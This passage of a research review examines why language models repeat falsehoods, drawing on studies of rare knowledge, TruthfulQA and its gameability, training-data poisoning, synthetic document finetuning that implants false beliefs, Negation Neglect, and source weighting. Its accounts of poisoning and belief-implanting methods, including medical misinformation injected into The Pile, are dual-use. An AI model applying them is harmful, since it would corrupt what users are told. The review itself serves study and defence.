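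Making models larger has not removed the problem. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 answered only 48 percent of questions about popular subjects correctly, and fewer about obscure ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, specialist, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. Some of these failures may involve facts that the model has stored but does not state, like the ones Gekhman and colleagues found with their probe.

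### Back to the sky

Rarity is a poor explanation for why a model would say the sky is purple. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely make up the capitals of countries, because every capital appears repeatedly in the training data. The same must be true of the sky's colour, so it adds nothing to the singleton rate. The incentive to guess doesn't explain the error either, because a model that is nearly certain the sky is blue would score best by answering "blue", whatever the penalty for errors.

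Missing information is a better explanation when the question is about a particular sky. A training corpus is unlikely to include the colour of the sky over a small village at seven o'clock last Tuesday evening, so a model that answers "purple" is guessing, though it could be right.

It may also work for everyday facts that reporting bias keeps out of text. Few people write down what colour the inside of a garden hose is, or whether a spoon dropped on a tiled floor makes more noise than a sock.

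But most of these facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Even if a model's training text never mentions a spoon and a sock hitting the same floor, it may include a lot about metal, cloth and noise, from which the model could work out the answer. The colour of a particular neighbour's front door is more like a birthday, because knowing about other doors helps only a little. *CoLoTa* (2025) makes a related distinction. Its questions require common sense about obscure subjects, whereas earlier studies of rare knowledge mainly tested whether models had memorised facts.

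Even for front doors, the minimum error rate the theorem guarantees is lower than it is for birthdays. If there are 11 possible colours, each question has only 10 wrong answers, and the second term in the formula is $2/10$, or 20 percentage points. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, the guaranteed minimum disappears. A model can still get the colour wrong, but a guess is much more likely to be right than it is for a birthday, and it should vary when someone asks again. A model that calls the sky purple every time, however the question is worded, is more likely to have learned a false association than to be missing a fact.

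## When the training text is false

A model can learn a false association even from text that nobody meant as fact, because next-word prediction treats sincere claims, satire and fiction alike. A gardener who misremembers the date of a frost is sincere, and someone who writes that breaking a mirror brings bad luck may be passing on a myth they believe. A satirist expects readers to notice that a claim is false, and a novelist who gives a planet a purple sky isn't making a claim about Earth.

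A model can correctly continue the novel with another purple sky, but it makes an error if it repeats the fiction in an answer about the real world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) records GPT-3 doing this. Asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. It also recommended inviting a suspected vampire into the house and staking them, although the question specified real life. Developers can remove honest mistakes from a corpus, but the false statements in a vampire novel aren't mistakes, so the model has to keep them separate from claims about the world. Labeling them as false may or may not help.

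### Questions about common misconceptions

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a myth or popular error. They were looking for false answers that the training text makes probable, which they call imitative falsehoods. GPT-3 made a different kind of mistake when it gave 14,812 as the answer to 1,241 times 123, which is 152,643. It did so because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, not because people often write 14,812. A larger model should make fewer mistakes of this kind. But it should also reproduce its training text more accurately, including popular errors, so it might give more imitative falsehoods.

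The early results fitted this prediction. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person who had internet access and about two minutes per question. The largest models generally did worst. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest gave the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

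As this example suggests, small models may have scored well partly because their answers contained so little information. Even "No comment" counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which measured how much probability they assigned to prepared true and false answers.

The selection of questions could also have produced the pattern, since Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. They didn't filter the questions against another family of models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, yet the largest of these was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These controls make odd wording an unlikely cause, but they don't show where any answer came from, because the researchers didn't count how often each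 myth appeared in the training text.

The trend later reversed. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reported that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones, and that larger base models seemed to do better too. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with one right and one wrong answer per question. Base models still scored well below assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for part of the improvement. A model trained on text that contains a myth therefore won't necessarily repeat it.

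High scores on the benchmark have also become harder to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations, and it scored 68.9 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Counting negations helped most, perhaps because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. The top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was lower, at 66.9 percent, but it belonged to a small model, Granite 3.3 8B, so the leaderboard probably lacks results for the strongest systems.

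*BenchMarker* (2026) found 47 percent of the benchmark online, so newer models may have read the questions and answers during training. It also warns that tests with hidden questions can exaggerate the problem, because a language model can often work out the question from the answer options. That warning doesn't apply to Namjoo and colleagues' classifier, which had no access to word meanings.

The same surface cues can mislead classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal representations. Namjoo and colleagues trained such classifiers on several models' representations of the benchmark's answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer contained the denials and hedges. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer only 26.7 percent of the time. Training it on 476 questions selected to reduce the cues raised this to 45 percent, still below chance.

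### How much false text it takes

Researchers can't tell from a benchmark score which passages led to an answer, but they can add falsehoods to the training text and observe the result. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 facts. They paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. The passages imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other kinds of writing, and the researchers varied the share of them that gave the wrong answer.

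When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time, and at 90 percent or more, over 55 percent of the time. Typically, 25 to 35 percent of replies matched neither the true answer nor the false one. This share changed little, so the models were replacing the true answer with the false one rather than becoming less certain.

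These numbers are close to what a model would produce if it gave each answer as often as that answer appeared in the training text. If 30 percent of replies matched neither answer, the false answer made up about 7 to 13 percent of the remaining replies when a tenth of the text was false, and about 39 to 47 percent when half of it was. Earlier training on the truth seems to have given the right answer only a modest advantage.

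Churina and colleagues also measured the models' preferences directly:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the right answer and $y^-$ the wrong one. A positive value means the model gives the right answer more probability. If it gives "cheetah" 0.6 and "tiger" 0.1, the difference is about 1.8, and it falls below zero once "tiger" becomes more probable. This switch tended to happen abruptly, after a long period with little change. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, so a fact as widely known as the colour of the sky may be more vulnerable than one would expect.

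A model could also give reasons for its new answer. In the first 300 training steps, models that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium explained coherently that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave wrong answers, but their explanations broke down into fragments and repetition. Their scores on a test of everyday reasoning also fell sharply, much more than those of models trained on true passages. The heavily trained models are therefore a poor guide to how an otherwise undamaged model with one false belief would behave.

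These percentages apply to a corpus made up entirely of passages about the test facts. In a general corpus, much smaller amounts of false text can matter. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). That is one token in 100,000. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, the change significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Alber and colleagues propose defending against this by checking a model's medical statements against a database of established relationships.

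The two results are compatible if the effect of false statements depends on their share of the passages on the same subject. One token in 100,000 may be a large part of a corpus's text about a particular drug. The same amount of text about a purple sky would be far outnumbered by passages in which the sky is blue, so it would probably affect the model much less.

### How long a falsehood lasts and where it spreads

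Later training might erase the effect of a false passage. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. Their dataset, Outlandish, contained five paragraph-length falsehoods, each in 200 wordings. They inserted these while training an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on ordinary instructions and responses, then continued training without them. The model could still predict the falsehoods' unusual key words 10,000 steps later. Even when a falsehood had been presented only ten times, the model could still predict some of its key words after that many steps.

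The model forgot two other kinds of paragraph faster. One used the same key words in sensible statements, and the other put the words of the falsehood in random order. The researchers conclude that a model remembers a text longest when it contradicts common knowledge but still makes sense. The claim that the sky is purple would fit that description.

The researchers tested whether the model could complete the paragraph, which is a weaker test than whether it would assert the content in answer to a question. The later training examples also probably contained little about the subjects of the five falsehoods, whereas the colour of the sky would keep coming up in ordinary web text. The researchers were also able to erase nearly all trace of the falsehoods, with little effect on the rest of the training, by periodically discarding all but the largest changes to the model's parameters.

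False text can also affect answers about things it never mentions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) expanded the Outlandish dataset to 1,320 texts built around 12 key words, including "purple", "mauve" and "vermilion". One text makes odd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model gave "vermilion" a higher probability as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. When asked about polluted water, the model answered that it is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

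The researchers call this priming and measure it with the ratio

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{key word})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{key word})}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over unrelated sentence openings on the same theme. Priming was strong mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in 1,000 in the original text, so that the word came as a surprise. A high ratio doesn't always mean frequent errors. If the probability of "purple" rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the ratio is 100, but the word will still appear only once in 1,000 samples.

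Priming makes it harder to trace a sky-is-purple error to its source. A search of the training data for false statements about the sky might find nothing if the model picked up the colour from a surprising passage about something else. Two changes to training, one to the texts and one to the updates, reduced priming by 50 to 95 percent without preventing the model from learning the new text.

### How deeply a model accepts a falsehood

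Whether a model completes a false paragraph, or repeats its claim when asked, is a shallow test of belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can come to treat an implanted falsehood as it treats facts it learned in pretraining. They call this belief depth. "Belief" here means only that the model applies a claim consistently across questions, tasks and challenges.

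Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, begins with a description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. In one example, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists types of document that could mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, and comes up with specific ideas for each. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an existing assistant to predict the words of both. The web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document make the assistant less likely to bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations.

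Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B and compared this method with two others. The first was prompting, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to persuade Llama of the claim. The second was direct editing, which changes the parameters that link a subject to an answer, for example so that the model names Rome as the capital of France.

They first measured generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model usually used the claim after prompting or document finetuning, but mostly did not after direct editing. The comparison may be unfair to direct editing, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into many short statements. "The sky is purple"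 is already a short statement, so direct editing might work better on it.

Prompting was much less robust than finetuning. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while finetuned models usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training a model on documents so that it would accept whatever facts appeared in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned claims more easily than one that had learned a single claim from 10,000 documents.

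Longer reasoning didn't help the finetuned models either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its implanted claims, with no consistent effect. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

The last measure used truth probes on the model's internal activations. Ordinary probes scored most implanted claims as true after both prompting and document finetuning. Since the prompted models abandoned those claims under pressure, such a score is weak evidence of a stable belief. The researchers also trained stricter probes on a mixture of implanted truths and falsehoods. These identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned events shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. Even when a probe identifies a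 falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. The probe may have relied on traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

Slocum and colleagues had more success with subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that children dream in black and white, than with egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The probability the model gave to a false answer before training predicted fairly well how well the training would work. For most claims, 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, were enough, but egregious claims needed more documents and more variety among them. For one egregious claim, 80 percent of direct answers agreed with it when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, compared with 50 percent when they repeated 2,000 documents.

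This is compatible with the finding that models retain contradictory texts longest, because the two studies measured different things. A model can retain a surprising paragraph well enough to complete it and still label its claim false when asked to look for errors.

### A model trained to say the sky is purple

The gravity claim is probably the best guide to how a model would treat a purple sky, since both contradict something basic that the model has read many times. The finetuned model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model trained on 40,000 documents about a purple sky might likewise answer "purple" when asked the sky's colour, then mark "purple" as a mistake in someone else's essay. The instruction to find mistakes wouldn't fully explain this, because models given the same instruction usually missed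 the more plausible falsehoods. A more likely explanation is that the model would still have access to what it learned about blue skies in pretraining.

A model trained on text saying the sky is purple would also be doing more than pretending. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but gave up the claim when told to examine its reasoning. The finetuned models mostly kept theirs, although less reliably for egregious claims.

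Suppose developers pretrain a model from scratch on a corpus in which every description of a clear midday sky calls it purple. The model would probably say "purple" however anyone phrased the question. It would have learned its corpus correctly, and the error would come from the corpus. A person who grew up in a windowless room with the same books would give the same answer, but that wouldn't show that books can't teach the colour of the sky. Accurate text should correct the model, just as accurate books would correct the person.

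A corpus that consistently described the sky as purple would be hard to write. If its writers changed only the statements about the sky's colour, other passages would contradict them, such as descriptions of sky-coloured flowers or explanations of how air scatters light. They could avoid this by exchanging "blue" and "purple" everywhere, including in physics textbooks. But then "purple" would be that corpus's word for blue, and the model would learn an unusual vocabulary instead of a false belief.

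### Would a sighted learner resist?

Someone might reply that a person with normal sight could read all 40,000 documents, look out of the window and see that they were wrong. If a text-only model accepts the same documents, perhaps that is because it can't see.

Looking out of the window provides evidence that doesn't depend on the documents. Other text can too, which is probably why the finetuned model could still reject the false law of gravity. The comparison is also unfair because the sighted person has already seen the sky thousands of times. A fair comparison would use a model that has read thousands of true descriptions of the sky, rather than the one trained on false books.

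Sight doesn't protect people from false text in general. Churina and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a falsehood seem truer even to people who have the correct knowledge. This supports the point only partly, because the psychology experiments they followed used general knowledge questions, which people can't answer by looking around. People may well be harder to persuade about something they can see at any moment.

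A direct test would train a text-only model and a similar vision-language model on the same documents about a purple sky, then question both without showing them a picture. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Churina and colleagues made this comparison. If the vision-language model resisted the false claim more, the reason might be its training on images, or it might be that it had more evidence about the sky. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give another text-only model extra true descriptions of the sky. If that model resisted just as well, the difference would not be due to sight itself.

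A vision-language model could also be misled about the sky's color, because anyone who could replace every sentence about the sky in its training corpus could also tint every photograph. A person looking out a window can check the documents against the sky itself, which the documents' writers don't control. A text-only model could do part of this if it received live readings from a light sensor as numbers and had learned how to interpret them.

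## When the model cannot weigh its sources

A text-only model can't look at the sky, so it has to judge each document by comparing it with others. Weighing a source means deciding how much its statement should count, given how reliable the source is, whether it is independent of the others, and what its writer intended. A source is reliable if it is usually right. Two sources are independent if neither copied the other and they didn't both copy a third. Intent matters because a novel, a denial and a retraction can all contain the words "the sky is purple" without claiming that it is.

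### Ten blog pages and two observatories

Suppose a corpus contains only twelve statements about the colour of the sky, which must be either blue or purple. Ten are copies of one blog post that gives the colour as purple, and the blogger is right 60 percent of the time. The other two come from observatories that made their own measurements and found blue. Each observatory is right 95 percent of the time. Before reading anything, a careful reader considers the two colours equally likely.

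A model that matches the counts gives purple a probability of 10/12, or 83 percent.

Taking reliability into account reverses this. By Bayes' rule, an independent source that is right with probability $r$ multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by $r/(1-r)$. That is 1.5 for the blogger and 19 for an observatory. A reader who mistakes the ten copies for the work of ten different bloggers would calculate

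$$\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{purple})} = \frac{19^2}{1.5^{10}} = \frac{361}{57.7} \approx 6.3$$

which makes blue about 86 percent likely. The answer is right, but five more copies of the post would be enough to make this reader favour purple.

A reader who recognises the copies counts the blogger once. The odds of blue are then 361/1.5, or about 241 to 1, so blue is over 99 percent likely no matter how many times people copy the post. If both observatories relied on the same instrument, they would also count as one source, and the probability of blue would fall to about 93 percent. If the blog post were a chapter of a novel, it wouldn't be evidence for either colour.

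This problem seldom arises for the real sky, because careless and careful writers agree that it is blue. Weighing sources matters more when many people repeat a false claim that they could check by looking. Many writers say that the blood in our veins is blue, although anyone who has watched a nurse take a blood sample has seen that it is dark red.

### Whether prediction teaches weighing

Nobody tells a model that one source is right 60 percent of the time and another 95 percent. There is an argument that it will learn to separate sources anyway, because doing so improves its predictions. Suppose 90 of 100 passages are weather reports with a blue sky and 10 come from a fantasy novel with a purple one. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving "blue" 0.9 and "purple" 0.1 every time. Its average prediction error, in bits, is

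$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

A model that recognises the novel by its dragons can predict both colours with certainty and reduce its error to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for telling fact from fiction, at least when the two look different.

This is a good argument that a model will learn which sources use which colour, but a weaker one that it will learn which source to believe. A model with zero error predicts the novel as well as it predicts the weather reports. When a user asks what colour the sky is, the question appears in neither, and the model's success at predicting both doesn't determine which one it will follow.

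A blog post, *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, takes this objection further. If a corpus contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat, a model of that corpus will give either answer, depending on the prompt, and will sound confident either way. According to the post, using only academic textbooks wouldn't help, because scientists disagree and theories replace one another, so no scientific corpus is consistent.

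Another blog post, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, describes a real case. Some websites give the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia as 1,622 metres, while others give 1,611, the result of an official survey in 2016. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the newer figure a probability of about 75 percent and the older one about 24 percent. GPT-4o gave the newer figure 99.3 percent, and produced it in 494 of 500 trials.

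When the blogger then began the prompt with an irrelevant remark about having $1,622 in a bank account, GPT-4o gave 1,622 metres a probability of 67.9 percent. This fits the objection well, since the model had learned both figures and a coincidence was enough to make it favour the wrong one. But without the remark, it strongly preferred the right figure. The blogger didn't count how often each figure appears online, so this preference could come from weighing sources or just from frequency.

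The usual reply to the objection is that true reports are consistent with each other and with other text, such as weather logs and research papers. People who look at the same sky tend to report the same colour without consulting one another, while mistaken reports can differ in many ways. If a model has to predict all of this text in a simple way, the simplest may be to rely on what is true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested part of this reply by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus, the errors were random. In another, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule. Because correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in both corpora, frequency couldn't explain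 any preference for the correct ones.

Measuring that preference is harder than it looks. Suppose half of all passages call the sky blue, and the other half are divided equally among purple, green, red, orange and pink. A model that only matches these frequencies will prefer blue to any one of the other colours, although half of its text is wrong. To avoid this, Krestnikov compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

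$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matched the frequencies would score exactly 50 percent. With random errors, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59 percent. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would have given 87 percent, which would have greatly exaggerated the preference. Smaller models scored below 50 percent, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in the corpus.

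When the false rule was consistent, models of every size scored between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter, so the models had no real preference for the truth. Models did favour the correct solution over one other false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a problem, but it is unclear why. Krestnikov ran two further experiments to show that models favour the truth because it is simpler to describe, but withdrew that conclusion because the experiments turned out to measure something else.

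Coherence therefore seems to protect a model somewhat against scattered mistakes, but little against a consistent falsehood. Ten texts that each give a different wrong colour for the sky would do less damage than ten copies of one blog post that calls it purple. However, these corpora contained little besides the problems themselves. In ordinary training text, a false claim about the sky would also conflict with passages about paint, photography and physics, and the experiment can't show how much that would help.

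### Learning whom to trust

People often learn which sources to trust from their track records. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a language model can do the same. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training texts defined these aliases, and each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, each representing a source.

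In the first stage, the researchers also trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each tagged as reliable or unreliable, without any questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag.

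The first stage had changed how the model learned from new text, since nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters. It also depended on how well the tags predicted reliability. The model ignored tags that were right half the time, but when they were right 95 percent of the time, it relied on them more than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers.

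Trust in the reliable tag doesn't easily explain one result. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on definitions with the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source, but they say they are unsure.

They also trained a probe to identify, from the model's activations, which tag had introduced an alias. The probe failed in the standard format, where the tag came first, then the alias, then the name. So the model seems to have absorbed claims from the bad source less fully in the first place, and probably wasn't remembering where a claim came from and rejecting it when asked. A person who remembers reading something in an unreliable blog can reconsider it if the blogger later proves trustworthy, but this model may have kept no record of the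 source that would let it do the same.

Web pages don't come with such clear tags, but developers could add the website's name to each page. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a similar tag can greatly affect how much knowledge a model stores. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits each model stored per parameter. An eighth of the text described people whose facts appeared 100 times each. The rest was "junk": biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, hardly any of whom appeared twice.

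The junk reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two. The models learned, without any explanation of the token, that it marked text worth remembering.

The junk wasn't false, though, and the other biographies were useful because their facts kept recurring. When Allen-Zhu and Li used junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it didn't harm the model's ability to learn useful facts, even without a token. These results show that a model can favour sources whose content it will need to predict again. That may help it learn from an encyclopedia, but could equally help it learn from a conspiracy site that other sites copy. A model that used only this method would have no basis for weighting the observatories above the blogger.

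To recognise truthful sources in general, a model would have to connect sources that are reliable about different things. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it does this by forming "personas", groups of writers who share features such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts. A model that has learned a truthful persona could apply it to a writer even on subjects where it has seen no direct evidence about that writer.

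Researchers trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some of Lin and colleagues' questions about common misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58 percent of its answers to unrelated questions from the same set as truthful, up from 32 percent before the training. When the researchers trained it on false answers instead, the figure was only 7 percent. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

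Alpaca could have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often right in this benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues later showed how much a classifier could achieve with such surface features. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised Alpaca's score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent, so at least in that case, the model probably learned something more general than the benchmark's quirks.

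The researchers used an artificial world of arithmetic for more control. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the symbol for addition might falsely mean subtraction. Labelled "agents" produced equations, and each agent used the true meaning with some probability. In one corpus, some agents were mostly truthful about every operator and others mostly untruthful. In another, different agents were truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group.

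The researchers then asked the model how a truthful agent would use an operator that it had never seen that agent use. The model gave the true answer only when the corpus contained a generally truthful group. When the corpus had only scattered sources of true answers, the model gave the untruthful answer for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the corpus was wrong about that operator.

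Probes also showed that the model computed both the true and the false result before answering, whichever agent the equation belonged to. If large models work similarly, training an assistant to be truthful may mostly change which answer it picks. That would explain why a model follows the weather report rather than the novel, which the argument from prediction does not. But the agents in this experiment had explicit labels, and the truthful ones agreed about nearly everything. A model trained on web pages has to infer who wrote each one, and writers who share a style and many beliefs may share false beliefs too.

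### Training on text marked as false

Krasheninnikov and colleagues had already found a hint that models don't reliably heed an explicit warning that a story is false, which should be easy if models learn to judge sources during training. When the researchers replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not", the model absorbed the "is" definitions better by one measure, but it showed no such difference on questions about attributes, such as which country a person lived in.

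Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on a much larger scale. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on the programming language Python. They then used synthetic document finetuning to train a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on documents about each claim. Every document began and ended with several sentences saying that the story was false and nobody should believe it.

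They then asked 50 questions about each claim, including some designed to check whether the model was only repeating the words. Before training, the model answered as if the claims were true 2.5 percent of the time. This rose to 88.6 percent after training on the documents with warnings and 92.4 percent after training on documents without them, so the warnings made almost no difference. The researchers call this Negation Neglect. They also found it in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

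Adding more warnings didn't help much. Even when a sentence denying the claim came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned it, the model came to assert the claims at a similar rate. The smaller Qwen model also learned claims as true when the documents presented them as fiction or gave them a 3 percent chance of being true. Its average rate of asserting them rose from 12 percent to above 97 percent in every version.

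Two changes in wording did help. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, reduced the rate to 39.9 percent, though this worked least well for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better, with rates of 0 and 7 percent for the two claims tested this way.

The 7 percent rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. After training on many documents stating that he was not, the model denied it in open-ended answers but still sometimes wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. When the researchers stopped training it to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 percent. The model seems to have learned the denial while also learning to associate the man with the word.

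A further experiment bears on the argument that learning to predict text teaches a model to weigh its sources. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on documents with repeated warnings, this time about an invented eruption of Mount Vesuvius. They also trained it to answer 150 questions about the eruption without accepting the claim. The model learned to predict the documents but denied the eruption in conversation. Its prediction error on similar documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as when it was trained without the added answers and came to assert the claim.

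A model could predict the documents equally well whether it denied or asserted the claim, because predicting that the warnings would appear didn't require treating them as true. When the researchers removed the added answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon asserted the claim again. They conclude that models have a bias toward treating such claims as true, but they don't know where the bias comes from.

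It would be surprising if ordinary pretraining worked this badly, since models know that Harry Potter isn't real, though they could have learned this from the many web pages that discuss the books as books rather than by recognising a novel as fiction. The researchers' informal experiments also suggest that models can favour true statements over false ones. When half of the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence, models rejected the more outrageous claims almost every time. In another trial, Kimi K2.5 learned about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco, then sometimes dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film.

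Retracted scientific papers may be a naturally occurring example of the same failure, because publishers often leave the text unchanged and add a notice at the top. In rough early tests, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings, even though it identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This is weak evidence, since the training data may also have included the original version, without the notice.

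The main experiments trained a model on many documents about one claim, using a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. In pretraining, a claim is spread among trillions of words about other things, so the results could differ. A small attempt to teach models in advance what the warnings meant had mixed or negative results. If Negation Neglect occurs in pretraining, a page headed "The following is a myth" could teach a model the myth, while a page stating that the sky isn't purple probably wouldn't teach it that the sky is purple.

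### Conflicting documents in the prompt

Qwen3.5-397B treated the claims as true 88.6 percent of the time after training on the documents, but only 15.3 percent of the time when it read the same documents and warnings in a prompt. A model reading a prompt can use the warning while it works out its answer, but after training it has only the changes the documents made to its parameters. A model that weighs two documents sensibly in a prompt may therefore have weighed them badly during training.

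Models can also have trouble weighing documents in a prompt, which matters because many assistants search the web and answer from the pages they find. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model agreed with it.

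The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what would raise the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing. Adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about made it considerably more convincing. With these models, a blog post headed "What colour is the sky?" might therefore win against an observatory's table of wavelengths more often than its reliability justifies.

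Wan and colleagues didn't include web addresses or publication dates, so the models had little to go on besides the writing, and references are easy to fake. They also tested early models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. The result shows that these models gave too much weight to relevance, but not how they would have used information about the source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested that directly with 13 newer open models. They took fictional people, buildings and products from an existing dataset, so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew, and altered one detail at a time. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers measured how much the model's answer changed when they named a source for each table:

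$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Here $A$ is the answer in one of the tables. Suppose the probability of $A$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when that table is attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. The source preference is then 0.2. The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour a table for its position.

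The models ranked sources in largely the same way. Overall, they preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences are sensible when there is nothing else to go on, and they should lead a model to choose an observatory over a blogger.

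But repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. A reader makes a similar mistake by counting ten copies of a blog post as ten separate sources. Schuster and colleagues developed further training that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original source preferences. A model can apparently learn to discount copies, but it doesn't reliably do so by default.

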